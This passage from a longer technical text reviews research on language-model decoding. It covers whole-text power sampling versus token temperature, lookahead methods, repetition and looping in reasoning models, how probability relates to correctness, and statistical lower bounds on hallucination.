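In theory there is a way to lower entropy without losing coverage. It applies the temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens. Braverman and colleagues take the probability of each complete text, raise it to a power b, and divide by a constant Z so that the results add up to one:

p_b(text) = p̂(text)^b / Z

They choose the b that gives the lowest log loss on human text. Since b = 1 is the original model, the loss cannot get worse. The choice also calibrates the entropy, for a reason that takes only a few lines. Write A for the average of −log p̂ over human texts and B for its average over texts drawn from the new model. Then

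log loss of the new model = bA + log Z

entropy of the new model = bB + log Z

The slope of the log loss as b changes is A − B. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so A equals B, and the log loss equals the entropy.

Applying a temperature at every token gives a different distribution. In a two-word example, a text begins with "A" 40% of the time and "B" 60%. Only one word can follow "A", while ten equally likely words can follow "B". The single text that begins with "A" therefore has a probability of 40%, and each of the ten that begin with "B" has a probability of 6%.

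A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them. At the first step, this changes "A" from 40% to 31% and "B" from 60% to 69%. The ten options after "B" remain equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead gives 0.4² = 0.16 for the one text that begins with "A" and 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 for the ten that begin with "B". After rescaling, "A" has 82% and "B" has 18%.

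| | Chance of "A" | Entropy of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 2.05 nats |
| Temperature 0.5 at each token | 31% | 2.21 nats |
| Whole texts squared | 82% | 0.90 nats |

The lower temperature made the whole text less certain because it favoured a first word that leads to more uncertainty afterwards. Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains more generally that token-level temperature favours tokens with many unlikely continuations, whereas raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power favours tokens with a few very likely ones.

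To get the effect of whole-text powers while writing one token at a time, a model would have to give each token a weight of

p̂(token)^b × Σ p̂(continuation | token)^b

where the sum runs over every way the text could go on. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) stresses that this second factor requires information about the rest of the text, which a token's own probability does not contain. In the example the factor is 1 for "A" and 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, for "B".

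The constant Z is a sum over all possible texts. This sum is easy to compute for two-word texts, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Approximate methods exist, mostly to improve answers to reasoning problems. But according to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), they fail to sample the intended distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computing.

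### Future-entropy scaling

Cao and colleagues replace the impossible sum with a quantity that a model could estimate. The future entropy of a token, F(token), is the entropy of everything the model would go on to write if it chose that token. The adjusted weight is

p̂(token)^b × exp(−(b − 1) × F(token))

A token loses weight if the text that follows it is uncertain. In the two-word example with b = 2, F is 0 for "A" and ln 10 for "B", so the weights are 0.16 and 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036, the same as when whole-text probabilities are raised to the power b. The match is exact because the ten continuations are equally likely. In general, the formula is an approximation, accurate when b is close to 1.

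The procedure works backwards from the last token and chooses a separate b_t for each position. The last position has no future, so the procedure only has to find the b_t that gives the lowest log loss there. It then samples continuations to estimate the future entropy one position earlier, trains a predictor on these estimates, chooses b_t for that position, and moves back again.

The theorem assumes that every predictor is wrong by at most δ nats on average, on prefixes taken from human text, and that each b_t is close enough to its best value for the slope of the loss to be at most ε. For texts of T tokens it then guarantees that

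|entropy − log loss| ≤ 2Tδ + ε × Σ b_t

and that the log loss is no higher than the original model's. The proof starts from a text written entirely by people and hands over one token at a time to the model, beginning at the end. Each change shifts the average by at most 2δ + b_t ε, and there are T changes. DAgger's guarantee adds up its costs in the same way, and both avoid quadratic growth by limiting what any one step can add.

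The result shows that a model can, in principle, generate stable text without giving up variety. The method cannot be used in practice, as the paper that proposes it acknowledges. It needs a separate predictor for every position and every possible token, or about 50 million predictors for texts of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. Training each one requires sampling many continuations.

The assumption about accuracy is also demanding. To guarantee a gap below 0.1 nats per token, the predictor's error δ has to be below 0.05 nats. Near the start of a 1,000-token text with an entropy of 2.5 nats per token, the future entropy is about 2,500 nats, so the predictor would have to be accurate to within one part in 50,000. Cao and colleagues think neural networks could learn to predict future entropy, but did not test how well.

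### Looking a few tokens ahead

Looking only a short way ahead takes much less computation. Braverman and colleagues had already adjusted each word's probability according to the entropy of the one word after it. For an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, this lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points, more than half of the gap in their table.

Ahmed and Singh extended the idea to modern models in January 2026 with a method called EPIC, which looks four tokens ahead. It multiplies each token's probability by exp(−λ × lookahead entropy), choosing the λ that minimises log loss on held-out text or on a larger model's output. The method favours predictable continuations when λ is positive and varied ones when it is negative.

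Calculating the lookahead entropy for 50,000 tokens at every step would be far too slow, so EPIC uses a standard trick to avoid most of the calculations. Adding a certain kind of random noise to every token's log probability and picking the token with the highest total is equivalent to drawing a token at random according to the tokens' probabilities. Because the lookahead entropy lies between known limits, most tokens' totals are too low to be the highest, whatever their lookahead entropy is. EPIC calculates it only for the rest, about four tokens per step in one of the paper's estimates.

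Ahmed and Singh had ChatGPT-5 judge each method's texts against those from min-p sampling, which keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. EPIC's stories won 58% of the time, compared with 54% for top-k and 51% for top-p sampling, and were also more varied. On news summaries, EPIC won 56% of the time and the next best method won 52%.

On a random subset of school-level mathematics problems, accuracy was 85.4% with EPIC and 79.3% with greedy search. All ten reported accuracies are multiples of 1/82, so the subset probably had 82 problems, and EPIC's lead over greedy search was probably five problems.

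Ahmed and Singh prove that EPIC does not raise the log loss and that it matches the lookahead entropy to its value in human text, but the second guarantee covers only single tokens added to human-written prefixes. In their measurements, the average entropy of texts generated with EPIC stayed close to the target, while top-p, top-k and min-p sampling all missed it. These comparisons do not include plain sampling, where the upward drift occurs.

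Average uncertainty can match its target even when some texts are far above it and others far below. EPIC uses one λ for each kind of text, so it pushes every text of that kind in the same direction. A positive λ makes a rambling passage more coherent, but it would also make a passage that has begun to repeat itself more repetitive.

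## When is a more probable text a better one?

Once a passage begins to repeat itself, its probability per token usually rises as its quality falls. One possible explanation is that the most probable text is a bad target, in which case even a perfect model could produce such passages when the decoder searches for probable text. Another is that the model has learned badly and assigns too much probability to repetition. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the training while keeping the search method the same, or by comparing models that should have learned the same distribution.

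### Training against repetition

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text deGeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blame log loss. They argue that it rewards a model for matching the whole distribution and puts little weight on which token ranks first, although greedy and beam search depend on the top of the ranking. It also trains the model on one prediction at a time, so it doesn't address errors that accumulate over a long text.

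When a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles continued 50-word openings with greedy search, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. The model also predicted repetition too often when predicting each next word of human text. Its top prediction was one of the previous 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word was one of those words 49% of the time.

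Comparing top predictions with human words is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect model's top predictions vary less than the text they predict. Suppose a name from the previous sentence has a 40% chance of coming next, and a hundred new words share the other 60% equally. The perfect model's top prediction would be the name every time, but writers would repeat it only 40% of the time.

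Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for every word c on a list of unwanted candidates:

penalty = −Σ log(1 − p(c))

A candidate word with a probability of 1% adds 0.01 nats to the penalty, and one with a probability of 90% adds 2.3. In the token-level version, the candidates are all the words already in the context except the actual next word. The sequence-level version trains the model on its own output. The model generates 100 words by greedy search, and the penalty applies to any word that belongs to a repeated sequence. Welleck and colleagues used this version only for a final 1,500 training updates.

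| Training | Repetition, greedy search | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both penalties to the original in 82% of comparisons. When the original used top-p sampling instead, they preferred the penalized model only 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant. A small group of language researchers preferred the penalized model to the original with top-p sampling 83% of the time.

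The sequence-level penalty cut repetition under beam search by a factor of 27 and hardly changed perplexity. Log loss on human text therefore barely reflects this repetition. This is a weakness of the objective, but it does not show that the original probabilities were wrong. The token-level penalty moves the model away from human writing, in which about half of all words have appeared recently, and raises the loss by about 0.05 nats per word. Training can apparently improve a model's most probable text while making its probabilities slightly worse.

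### How repetition reinforces itself

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repeating a sentence affects a model's predictions. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and a random word generator. They copied each sentence 100 times in a row and recorded the probability a transformer gave every word in every copy.

After a sentence was repeated once, more than 90% of its words were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with each copy until they levelled off, even when the words were random. The rise was steeper for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy search produces such sentences, so it is especially likely to get stuck repeating them.

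Searching for the most probable text favors staying in a loop once the text has entered one, because almost any sensible way out makes the whole text less probable. A hundred tokens with a probability of 99% each carry a total of about 1 nat of information, whereas a hundred tokens of human prose carry about 250 nats under GPT-2, based on the perplexity that Holtzman and colleagues measured.

A wider search can still help if it finishes before it reaches a repetitive loop. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a company system that explains financial software and fell into loops in 75% to 80% of its batch runs. Beam search with a width of five never looped when it stopped as soon as it had five complete outputs. Without that stopping rule, it had a repetition rate of 60%.

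Xu and colleagues think the model has learned to copy too readily, since only 0.02% of sentences in their Wikipedia text repeat the one before. But a perfect model would also reinforce repetition if its training text contained a few broken pages. Suppose sentences on ordinary pages repeat the previous one 0.02% of the time, and one page in 100,000 repeats a single sentence forever. After one repetition, the chance that the page is broken is about 5%. After two, it is 99.6%, so a perfect model would predict a third.

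DITTO, a remedy for repetition, trains the model on artificially repeated sentences and teaches it to give each successive copy a lower probability. It reduced repetition without raising perplexity. As with unlikelihood training, this shows that a model can learn to behave better in repetitive contexts, and that ordinary text provides little training signal for doing so.

Researchers have not settled what causes the copying. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on copying circuits inside the trained network. The two may be linked, because the amount of repetition in the training text affects whether such circuits form. The experiments that best establish a cause involve only a few models, which the researchers trained themselves.

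### Why students loop more than their teachers

Severe looping has returned in reasoning models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *WAIT, WAIT, WAIT... WHY DO REASONING MODELS LOOP?*, tested nine of them on problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if the same 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times.

All nine models looped, repeating the same text over and over, at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more. With greedy search, Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. Two OpenThinker3 models also looped more than their teacher, QwQ-32B. They looped in 30% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters and 10% at 7 billion, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B.

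Greedy search uses only the model's probabilities, so a student that had copied its teacher exactly would loop just as often. Bad modes would affect both models equally, so they cannot explain a gap between 4% and 30%. Pipis and colleagues therefore point to errors in learning. The effect of problem difficulty fits this explanation too, since the smaller OpenThinker3 looped on 51% of attempts at hard problems and 13% of attempts at easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, as they often solved an easy problem and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present the answer.

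The researchers also cut off one of the student's responses just before its final loop and had both models continue from there. With greedy search, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7, and GPT-5 judged that one of the student's and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight. Both models continued from the same prefix, so the difference came from their predictions, though the test covered only one problem.

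### Two ways to get stuck

Pipis and colleagues adapted Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task to study how learning errors turn into loops. A start node leads to a junction with five separate paths, one of which leads to the goal. The training texts are walks that, at each step, have a 70% chance of moving towards the goal and a 30% chance of jumping back to the start. Greedy search would always move forward if the model had learned these probabilities exactly.

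The difficult step is choosing a path at the junction. If a network cannot tell n paths apart, log loss is lowest when it divides the 70% evenly:

probability of each path = 0.7/n, probability of going back = 0.3

With five paths, each has a probability of 14%, which is lower than the probability of going back, so greedy search loops between the junction and the start. The same happens with three or more paths. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, because greedy search takes an easy step that makes no progress over a hard one that does. A transformer with 85 million parameters reached the goal in only 5.5% of greedy attempts, although choosing a path at random would succeed 20% of the time. When the paths were shorter, the network learned to choose the right one and stopped looping.

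The even split is perfectly calibrated, because the walk does go back 30% of the time and, across junctions that the network cannot distinguish, takes each of the other paths 14% of the time. The network lacks the information about which path is right, and the word-frequency model has the same kind of defect. A model can therefore loop because of what it has not learned, even if its next-token probabilities pass every calibration test.

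The second mechanism requires only tiny errors in the probabilities. In another version of the task, the walk picks a path at random on every visit to the junction and starts again if the path is wrong. Each path should have a probability of 20%, and the trained network's estimates were close. But they tended to favour the same paths on later visits, so greedy search kept retrying those paths and succeeded only 44% of the time. The most probable path stayed the same between consecutive visits in 80% of cases. The second most probable path did so in 60%, even though greedy search never writes the second-ranked path at a given visit, so the network was not just copying the path already written.

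This second case fits the mode argument well, because the task requires variety and always taking the most probable token removes it. If all five probabilities were exactly equal, a greedy search that always broke ties the same way would retry one path forever.

A little bad data makes either kind of loop harder to leave. When endless loops made up 0.1% of the training walks in Pipis and colleagues' first task, the probability of going back climbed towards 100% as a loop continued. Without those walks, it stayed roughly constant. A perfect model of the data would show the same rise, as in the example of the broken pages.

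Raising the temperature almost completely counteracts the second mechanism. At a temperature of 1, the network's walks were about 30 tokens long, as short as the training walks, and accuracy was about 99% at every positive temperature tested. Raising the temperature only partly counteracts the first mechanism, because randomness can get a model out of a loop but does not teach it the step it was missing. In a variant where the training walks also explored wrong paths, the network at a temperature of 1 reached the goal 72% of the time, and its walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for an exact model. The real students also rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

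Model error therefore seems to be the main reason one model loops more than another, while greedy search explains how small errors turn into endless repetition. These were reasoning models, but a distilled student model learns much like a base model, by predicting the next token of fixed texts. Base models may loop less on ordinary prose, which contains far less backtracking and restating than written-out reasoning.

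### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Loops are an extreme case, but text that is only somewhat more probable than a typical sample may well be better. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each whole text to a power α, usually 4, instead of lowering the temperature at each token. They call this power sampling.

They approximate the sharpened distribution by repeated rewriting. The procedure picks a random position in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and decides which version to keep. If the rewrites came from plain sampling, the chance of keeping a new version would be

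min(1, (p_new / p_old)^(α − 1))

With α at 4, a more probable version would always replace the old one, and a version half as probable would replace it one time in eight. Karan and Du draw their rewrites at a low temperature, so this rule needs a correction. They build the text in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewrites per block. This method takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

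The table shows accuracy for two base models on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and hard science questions (GPQA). The last column shows their accuracy after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
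| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

Power sampling beat plain sampling by 4 to 29 percentage points without further training. But lowering the temperature alone accounts for more than 60% of every gain, probably because it removes many of the stray tokens that spoil plain samples. On GPQA, which has 198 questions, power sampling's additional gain over low temperature was about three questions for one model and seven for the other. Accuracy on MATH500 was highest at α = 4, and Karan and Du do not expect maximizing probability to give the best reasoning, which is consistent with the likelihood trap in open-ended text.

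Later tests found smaller benefits. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Power sampling raised the accuracy of three base models on MATH500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points. On the harder AIME problems, it did better in one of four comparisons and slightly or clearly worse in the others. Sharpening also increased looping on AIME. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

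*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* concludes that sharpening helps only if the model is already reasonably suited to the task. It also finds that a much simpler method, best-of-N, often does as well or better. Best-of-N draws several complete answers and keeps the one that scores highest. On GPQA with a Qwen base model, one version of best-of-N reached 32.2%, compared with 28.0% for a fast approximation to power sampling.

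### Across questions and within one question

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, explain why the results vary so much. They tested base and tuned models from the Qwen and Olmo families with eight decoding methods on MATH500, HumanEval, three question-answering benchmarks (GPQA, MMLU and MedQA), and IFEval, which tests instruction following. They checked separately whether probability correlates with correctness across questions, among several answers to one question, across settings of one decoding method, and across methods.

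Across questions, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct. This relationship was strongest on MATH500 and depended much more on the model and benchmark than on the decoding method. The relationship mostly disappeared among answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers per question at a temperature of 0.25 and found correlations scattered evenly around zero, except on MATH500, where the average was positive. The low temperature may have hidden part of the effect, because it leaves out the least probable answers.

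The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time, with log probabilities of −10 for right answers and −9 for wrong ones. On a hard question it is correct 10% of the time, with log probabilities of −40 for right answers and −39 for wrong ones. An answer near −10 is far more likely to be right than one near −40, but on each question the wrong answers are more probable than the right ones. Here, probability indicates how easy the question is but doesn't help in choosing an answer to it.

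Power sampling depends on the comparison within a question. Zenn and Geiping show that as α rises, accuracy on a question changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log probability. For answers that are either right or wrong, this is

rate of change = P × (1 − P) × gap

where P is the current accuracy and the gap is the average log probability of right answers minus that of wrong ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same kind of gap to identify when sharpening helps and when it harms. With an accuracy of 50% and a gap of 2 nats, raising α from 1 to 1.1 adds about 5 percentage points. With a gap of −2 nats, it removes about 5.

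The gap can be negative even when most of the model's answers are right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, spread over 60 wordings with a probability of 1% each, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, spread over four wordings with a probability of 10% each. Raising the whole-text probabilities to the power 4 and renormalizing cuts the accuracy from 60% to 0.15%, because each right wording is less probable than each wrong one.

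Across questions on IFEval, base models' more probable responses followed the instructions less often, while tuned models showed a small positive correlation between probability and instruction following. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have seen too few examples of following instructions, or may fail to distinguish a likely continuation from one that also obeys the formatting rules. Short responses tend to be more probable, but this probably doesn't fully explain the negative correlation, since dividing log probability by length made little difference to the correlations across questions.

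This result is compatible with the evidence that base models are calibrated about meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how many samples agreed, after showing the model five examples. Zenn and Geiping measured the probability of a single wording and gave base models only the instruction, which is less like ordinary training text.

### Changing the decoder

Zenn and Geiping found that adjusting a decoding method, for example by lowering the temperature or drawing more answers in best-of-N, almost always produced more probable text, but accuracy rose in about half of cases and fell in the rest. Even at its best setting, no method reliably beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.25 across the benchmarks. The power-sampling methods consistently produced more probable text but only sometimes improved accuracy, with their clearest advantage on MATH500. Karan and Du's largest gains in mathematics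 therefore come from the benchmark where probability is the best guide to accuracy. Zenn and Geiping tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and limited answers to 3,072 tokens, so larger models or longer answers could behave differently.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that less probable tokens can be better. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version trained by reinforcement learning. Wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, they used the trained model's token, and they sampled everything else from the base model. The trained model's tokens made up about 4% of the text and were never the base model's most probable ones. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

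For comparison, they kept the trained model's usual opening word, "Alright", but used the base model's top token wherever the two models later disagreed. Accuracy was then only 14.7%. At these few positions, the base model's most probable tokens led to fewer correct answers. The better responses were also nearly twice as long as the base model's, so their total probability was probably lower.

Sharpening can also make majority votes less accurate even when it raises the average accuracy of single answers. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly judged power sampling by single-answer accuracy and by whether at least one of several answers is right. Suppose sharpening raises accuracy from 60% to 95% on one question and lowers it from 55% to 40% on another, where all the wrong answers are the same. Average accuracy rises from 57.5% to 67.5%, but a majority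 vote over many samples now gets only the first question right, whereas before sharpening it got both.

### Which comparisons are informative

When a model is good at a certain kind of question, comparing the probabilities of its answers to different questions of that kind helps show which answers are more likely to be correct. Zenn and Geiping found that the link between probability and correctness was stronger where accuracy was higher. For base models, the correlation between the strength of this link and accuracy was 0.66. Someone with a thousand answers to mathematics problems could sensibly check the least probable ones first. The same rule would fail for a base model's responses to instructions, so it needs testing on answers that someone has already marked.

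Comparing the probabilities of different answers to one question is usually uninformative. Counting how often each answer is sampled works better. When Zenn and Geiping weighted each sample's vote by its probability, the vote was often less accurate than a simple majority. Counting also avoids the problem in the example with 60 wordings, because it adds together all the ways of giving the same answer.

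Comparing decoders by the probability of their output also doesn't show which is better, so the setting has to be chosen by measuring accuracy on the task. Karan and Du's test on general requests, such as writing emails and recommending films, is the closest of these experiments to open-ended writing. Low temperature and power sampling both favour more probable text, but with Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature lowered the score from 7.1 to 5.3, while power sampling raised it to 8.6.

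## What a model's probabilities say about a claim in a long text

A long text can be partly right, so its reader needs to know which claims to trust. The probability that a model gives to a sentence in a generated biography measures how likely those words were to come next, which can be far from the chance that the claim is true.

A model can give a sentence a low probability even when it gives the claim a high one, partly because a claim can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model names Lyon in 90% of its answers when asked where a scientist was born. In a biography, it could write "She was born in Lyon" or "A native of Lyon, she", or it could start with her parents, so any one sentence may have a probability of only a few percent. Probability is also split within a sentence. If 60% of biographies continue "She was born in" with a year, only 40% is left for places, and "Lyon" gets 90% of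 that, or about 36%.

Averaging over tokens can cause the opposite error. If "was", "born", "in" and "Lyon" have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 98% and 20%, the average is 76%. But the first three tokens are easy to predict in any biography, and only the last one depends on where the person was born.

The probability also reflects what people write, which may differ from what happened. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence saying that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. People often write such sentences, so a phone keyboard that suggests words should predict them. But if a model makes up the woman, the restaurant and the day, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

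### Twenty claims in one biography

Most long texts would contain errors even if the model gave every claim a correct probability. If a biography makes 20 claims and each is 90% likely to be true, two will be false on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that the biography contains none is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Each claim would have to be 96.6% likely to be true for the biography to have a 50% chance of containing no errors, and 99.5% likely for it to have a 90% chance.

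The 12% chance of an error-free biography assumes that errors are independent, though the average of two errors does not. Suppose the model confuses the subject with someone else in 10% of its biographies, and that 45% of the claims in those biographies are true, compared with 95% in the others. The overall rate is still 90%. The confused biographies have 11 errors on average and the others have one. The chance of an error-free biography rises to 32% because the errors are concentrated in fewer texts.

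When errors cluster like this, checking one claim gives information about the others. If a reader finds that a randomly chosen claim is false, the chance that the model has confused two people rises from 10% to 55%, and the chance that any given one of the other claims is false rises from 10% to about 33%.

### How an early false claim changes later probabilities

Suppose the scientist was a physicist, and the model gives "physicist" a probability of 90% and "chemist" 10%. It would say that she won a chemistry prize 90% of the time after calling her a chemist, but only 2% of the time after calling her a physicist. Before it mentions her profession, the probability of a chemistry prize is therefore

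0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108

or about 11%. If sampling happens to pick "chemist", this rises to 90%. Both numbers may be perfectly good predictions of text, since biographies of chemists who win prizes do usually mention chemistry prizes. But a reader who looks only at the sentence about the prize will see 90% for a claim to which the model gave 11% before the mistake. The only sign of doubt is the 10% for "chemist", several sentences earlier.

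This problem can occur even if the model predicts no worse after its own text. It is separate from snowballing, in which a model generates further false claims that support an earlier mistake, although the two can occur together.

### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model must produce false claims at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors. Researchers call plausible false claims hallucinations. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch, which nobody can work out from general rules. It assumes that:

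- Each document contains at most one claim, and every claim in the training text is true.
- The documents are independent samples from a source that does not change, and the model writes without a prompt.
- False claims vastly outnumber true ones, with at most e^(−s) true claims for every false one.
- The training text gives no clue about claims it does not contain, so all unseen claims are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

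Calibration here applies to the content of claims, so it adds together all the ways of wording each one. If one takes all the claims that the model generates with probability z, their average frequency in the source must also be z. Let C be the model's departure from this condition, n the number of training documents, and M the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by n. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

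rate of false claims ≥ M − C − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

With a million documents, s = 20 and δ = 1%, the last two terms add up to about 0.6 percentage points. So if 20% of the training documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a perfectly calibrated model must make false claims at least 19.4% of the time.

The proof relies on the Good–Turing estimate described earlier. In the example, it implies that about 20% of further documents from the source would contain facts missing from the training text. A calibrated model must therefore assign about that much probability to unseen claims. The training text doesn't show which of these claims are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

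A model could avoid false claims by only repeating facts from its training text. It would then give those facts 100% of the probability even though they make up about 80% of the source, so C would be about 20% and the lower bound would fall to zero. Calibration does not guarantee a low rate of false claims, because a model that chose uniformly among all possible claims would be calibrated and almost always wrong.

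The theorem helps identify which parts of a biography are most at risk of being invented. A minor official's birthday, which may appear in a single obituary, is more at risk than Einstein's, which appears in thousands of texts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to published articles, because most references appear many times. They suggest other causes for these inventions, such as a model's limited capacity.

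### How far the theorem applies

Its least realistic assumption is that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true. Someone born in Lyon probably speaks French, even if no document mentions it. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the original assumptions leave a model almost no chance of making a true claim that was not in its training text. They instead allow a group of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among the claims that a model makes from this group, the expected ratio of true to false ones is

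between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β)

If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes on average one true claim for each false one, and if the chance is 90%, it makes nine. In experiments on predicting new materials and modifications to DNA, models made more correct discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. Having many such facts in the training data can thus lead to both false claims and new true ones.

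Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the original relationship on simple models that choose each word based on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 facts about films and varied how often each fact was repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false claims rose from about 0% to 50%. This fits the theorem, because the models became less calibrated as that share increased, which lowers the theorem's bound.

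Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned transformers on biographical text. They deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some training examples, which gave some known facts too much probability. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced false claims by up to 40% while accuracy stayed the same, and the reduction was significant in six of eight set-ups.

Poor calibration does not by itself stop a model from making false claims. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the assumption that claims outside the training data are equally likely to be true, but drop the requirement of calibration. They prove that, under this assumption, any model that makes such claims will, with high probability, make some false ones. Miscalibration reduces false claims only if it moves probability towards claims in the model's training data.

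It is also unclear how well real base models satisfy the theorem's condition. Next-token calibration is not enough to satisfy it, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that calibration over whole claims may be impossible to measure in practice. Tests on short answers show that base models are often semantically calibrated, but those tests cover only the most common answer to each question. The theorem explains why a good predictor of text would make false claims, but it does not give a usable error rate for a particular model's biographies.

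### From judging claims to generating them

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to errors of any kind. They relate a model's errors to an easier task, which is deciding whether a given text is valid. Half of the test items are valid texts from the training distribution, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. One accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If V is the number of valid texts, then

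rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged texts) − V/E − δ

Here δ is the gap, described earlier, between the share of model samples above the threshold and the share of real texts above it. Training on log loss tends to keep this gap small.

Suppose the model knows the birthdays of 80% of the people it is asked about, and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for the other 20%. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. An unknown person's real birthday gets a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold, so the judge wrongly rejects it. Real birthdays make up half of the test items, so the judge is wrong on 10% of all items. Doubling this gives 20%, and the V/E term subtracts about half a percentage point, counting "I don't know" as a second valid answer. Since δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least about 19.5% of the time. Its actual error rate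 is 19.9%, slightly below 20% because it occasionally guesses an unknown birthday correctly.

This result also covers errors that more facts would not prevent. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence starting with "He". If the only valid endings are "her mind" and "his mind" respectively, a trigram model must be wrong at least half the time. These errors come from misspecification, meaning that no trigram model can represent the correct rule.

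The proof doesn't depend on models generating one token at a time. The same bound would apply to a model that produced whole texts at once, so exposure bias isn't needed to explain why base models generate false claims, though it can still add errors.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no false claims. But it would be a poor model of human text, because people writing a biography rarely stop to say they don't know something.

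### Whether more data can remove the errors

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a separate argument, based on computability theory, that every language model must give wrong answers to infinitely many inputs, but prove that those inputs can have an arbitrarily small total probability. For example, if each whole number i is drawn with probability (1/2)^(i+1), the infinitely many numbers larger than 20 together come up less than once in a million draws.

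The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data. With enough correct examples, nearly every question a user is likely to ask will already be in the data. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Even ten characters, each a letter or a space, can form more than 200 trillion strings, and most questions are much longer. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no method can do much better without further assumptions about language.

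This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's lower bound. If the data cover almost everything the model will have to say, few facts appear only once and the bound is close to zero. Kalai and Vempala note that in practice the share of items seen once often stays roughly constant as datasets grow. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which leaves more facts with only one mention. More data should reduce errors about the facts it repeats, but it also introduces new facts that appear only once.

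### Confidence across a long answer

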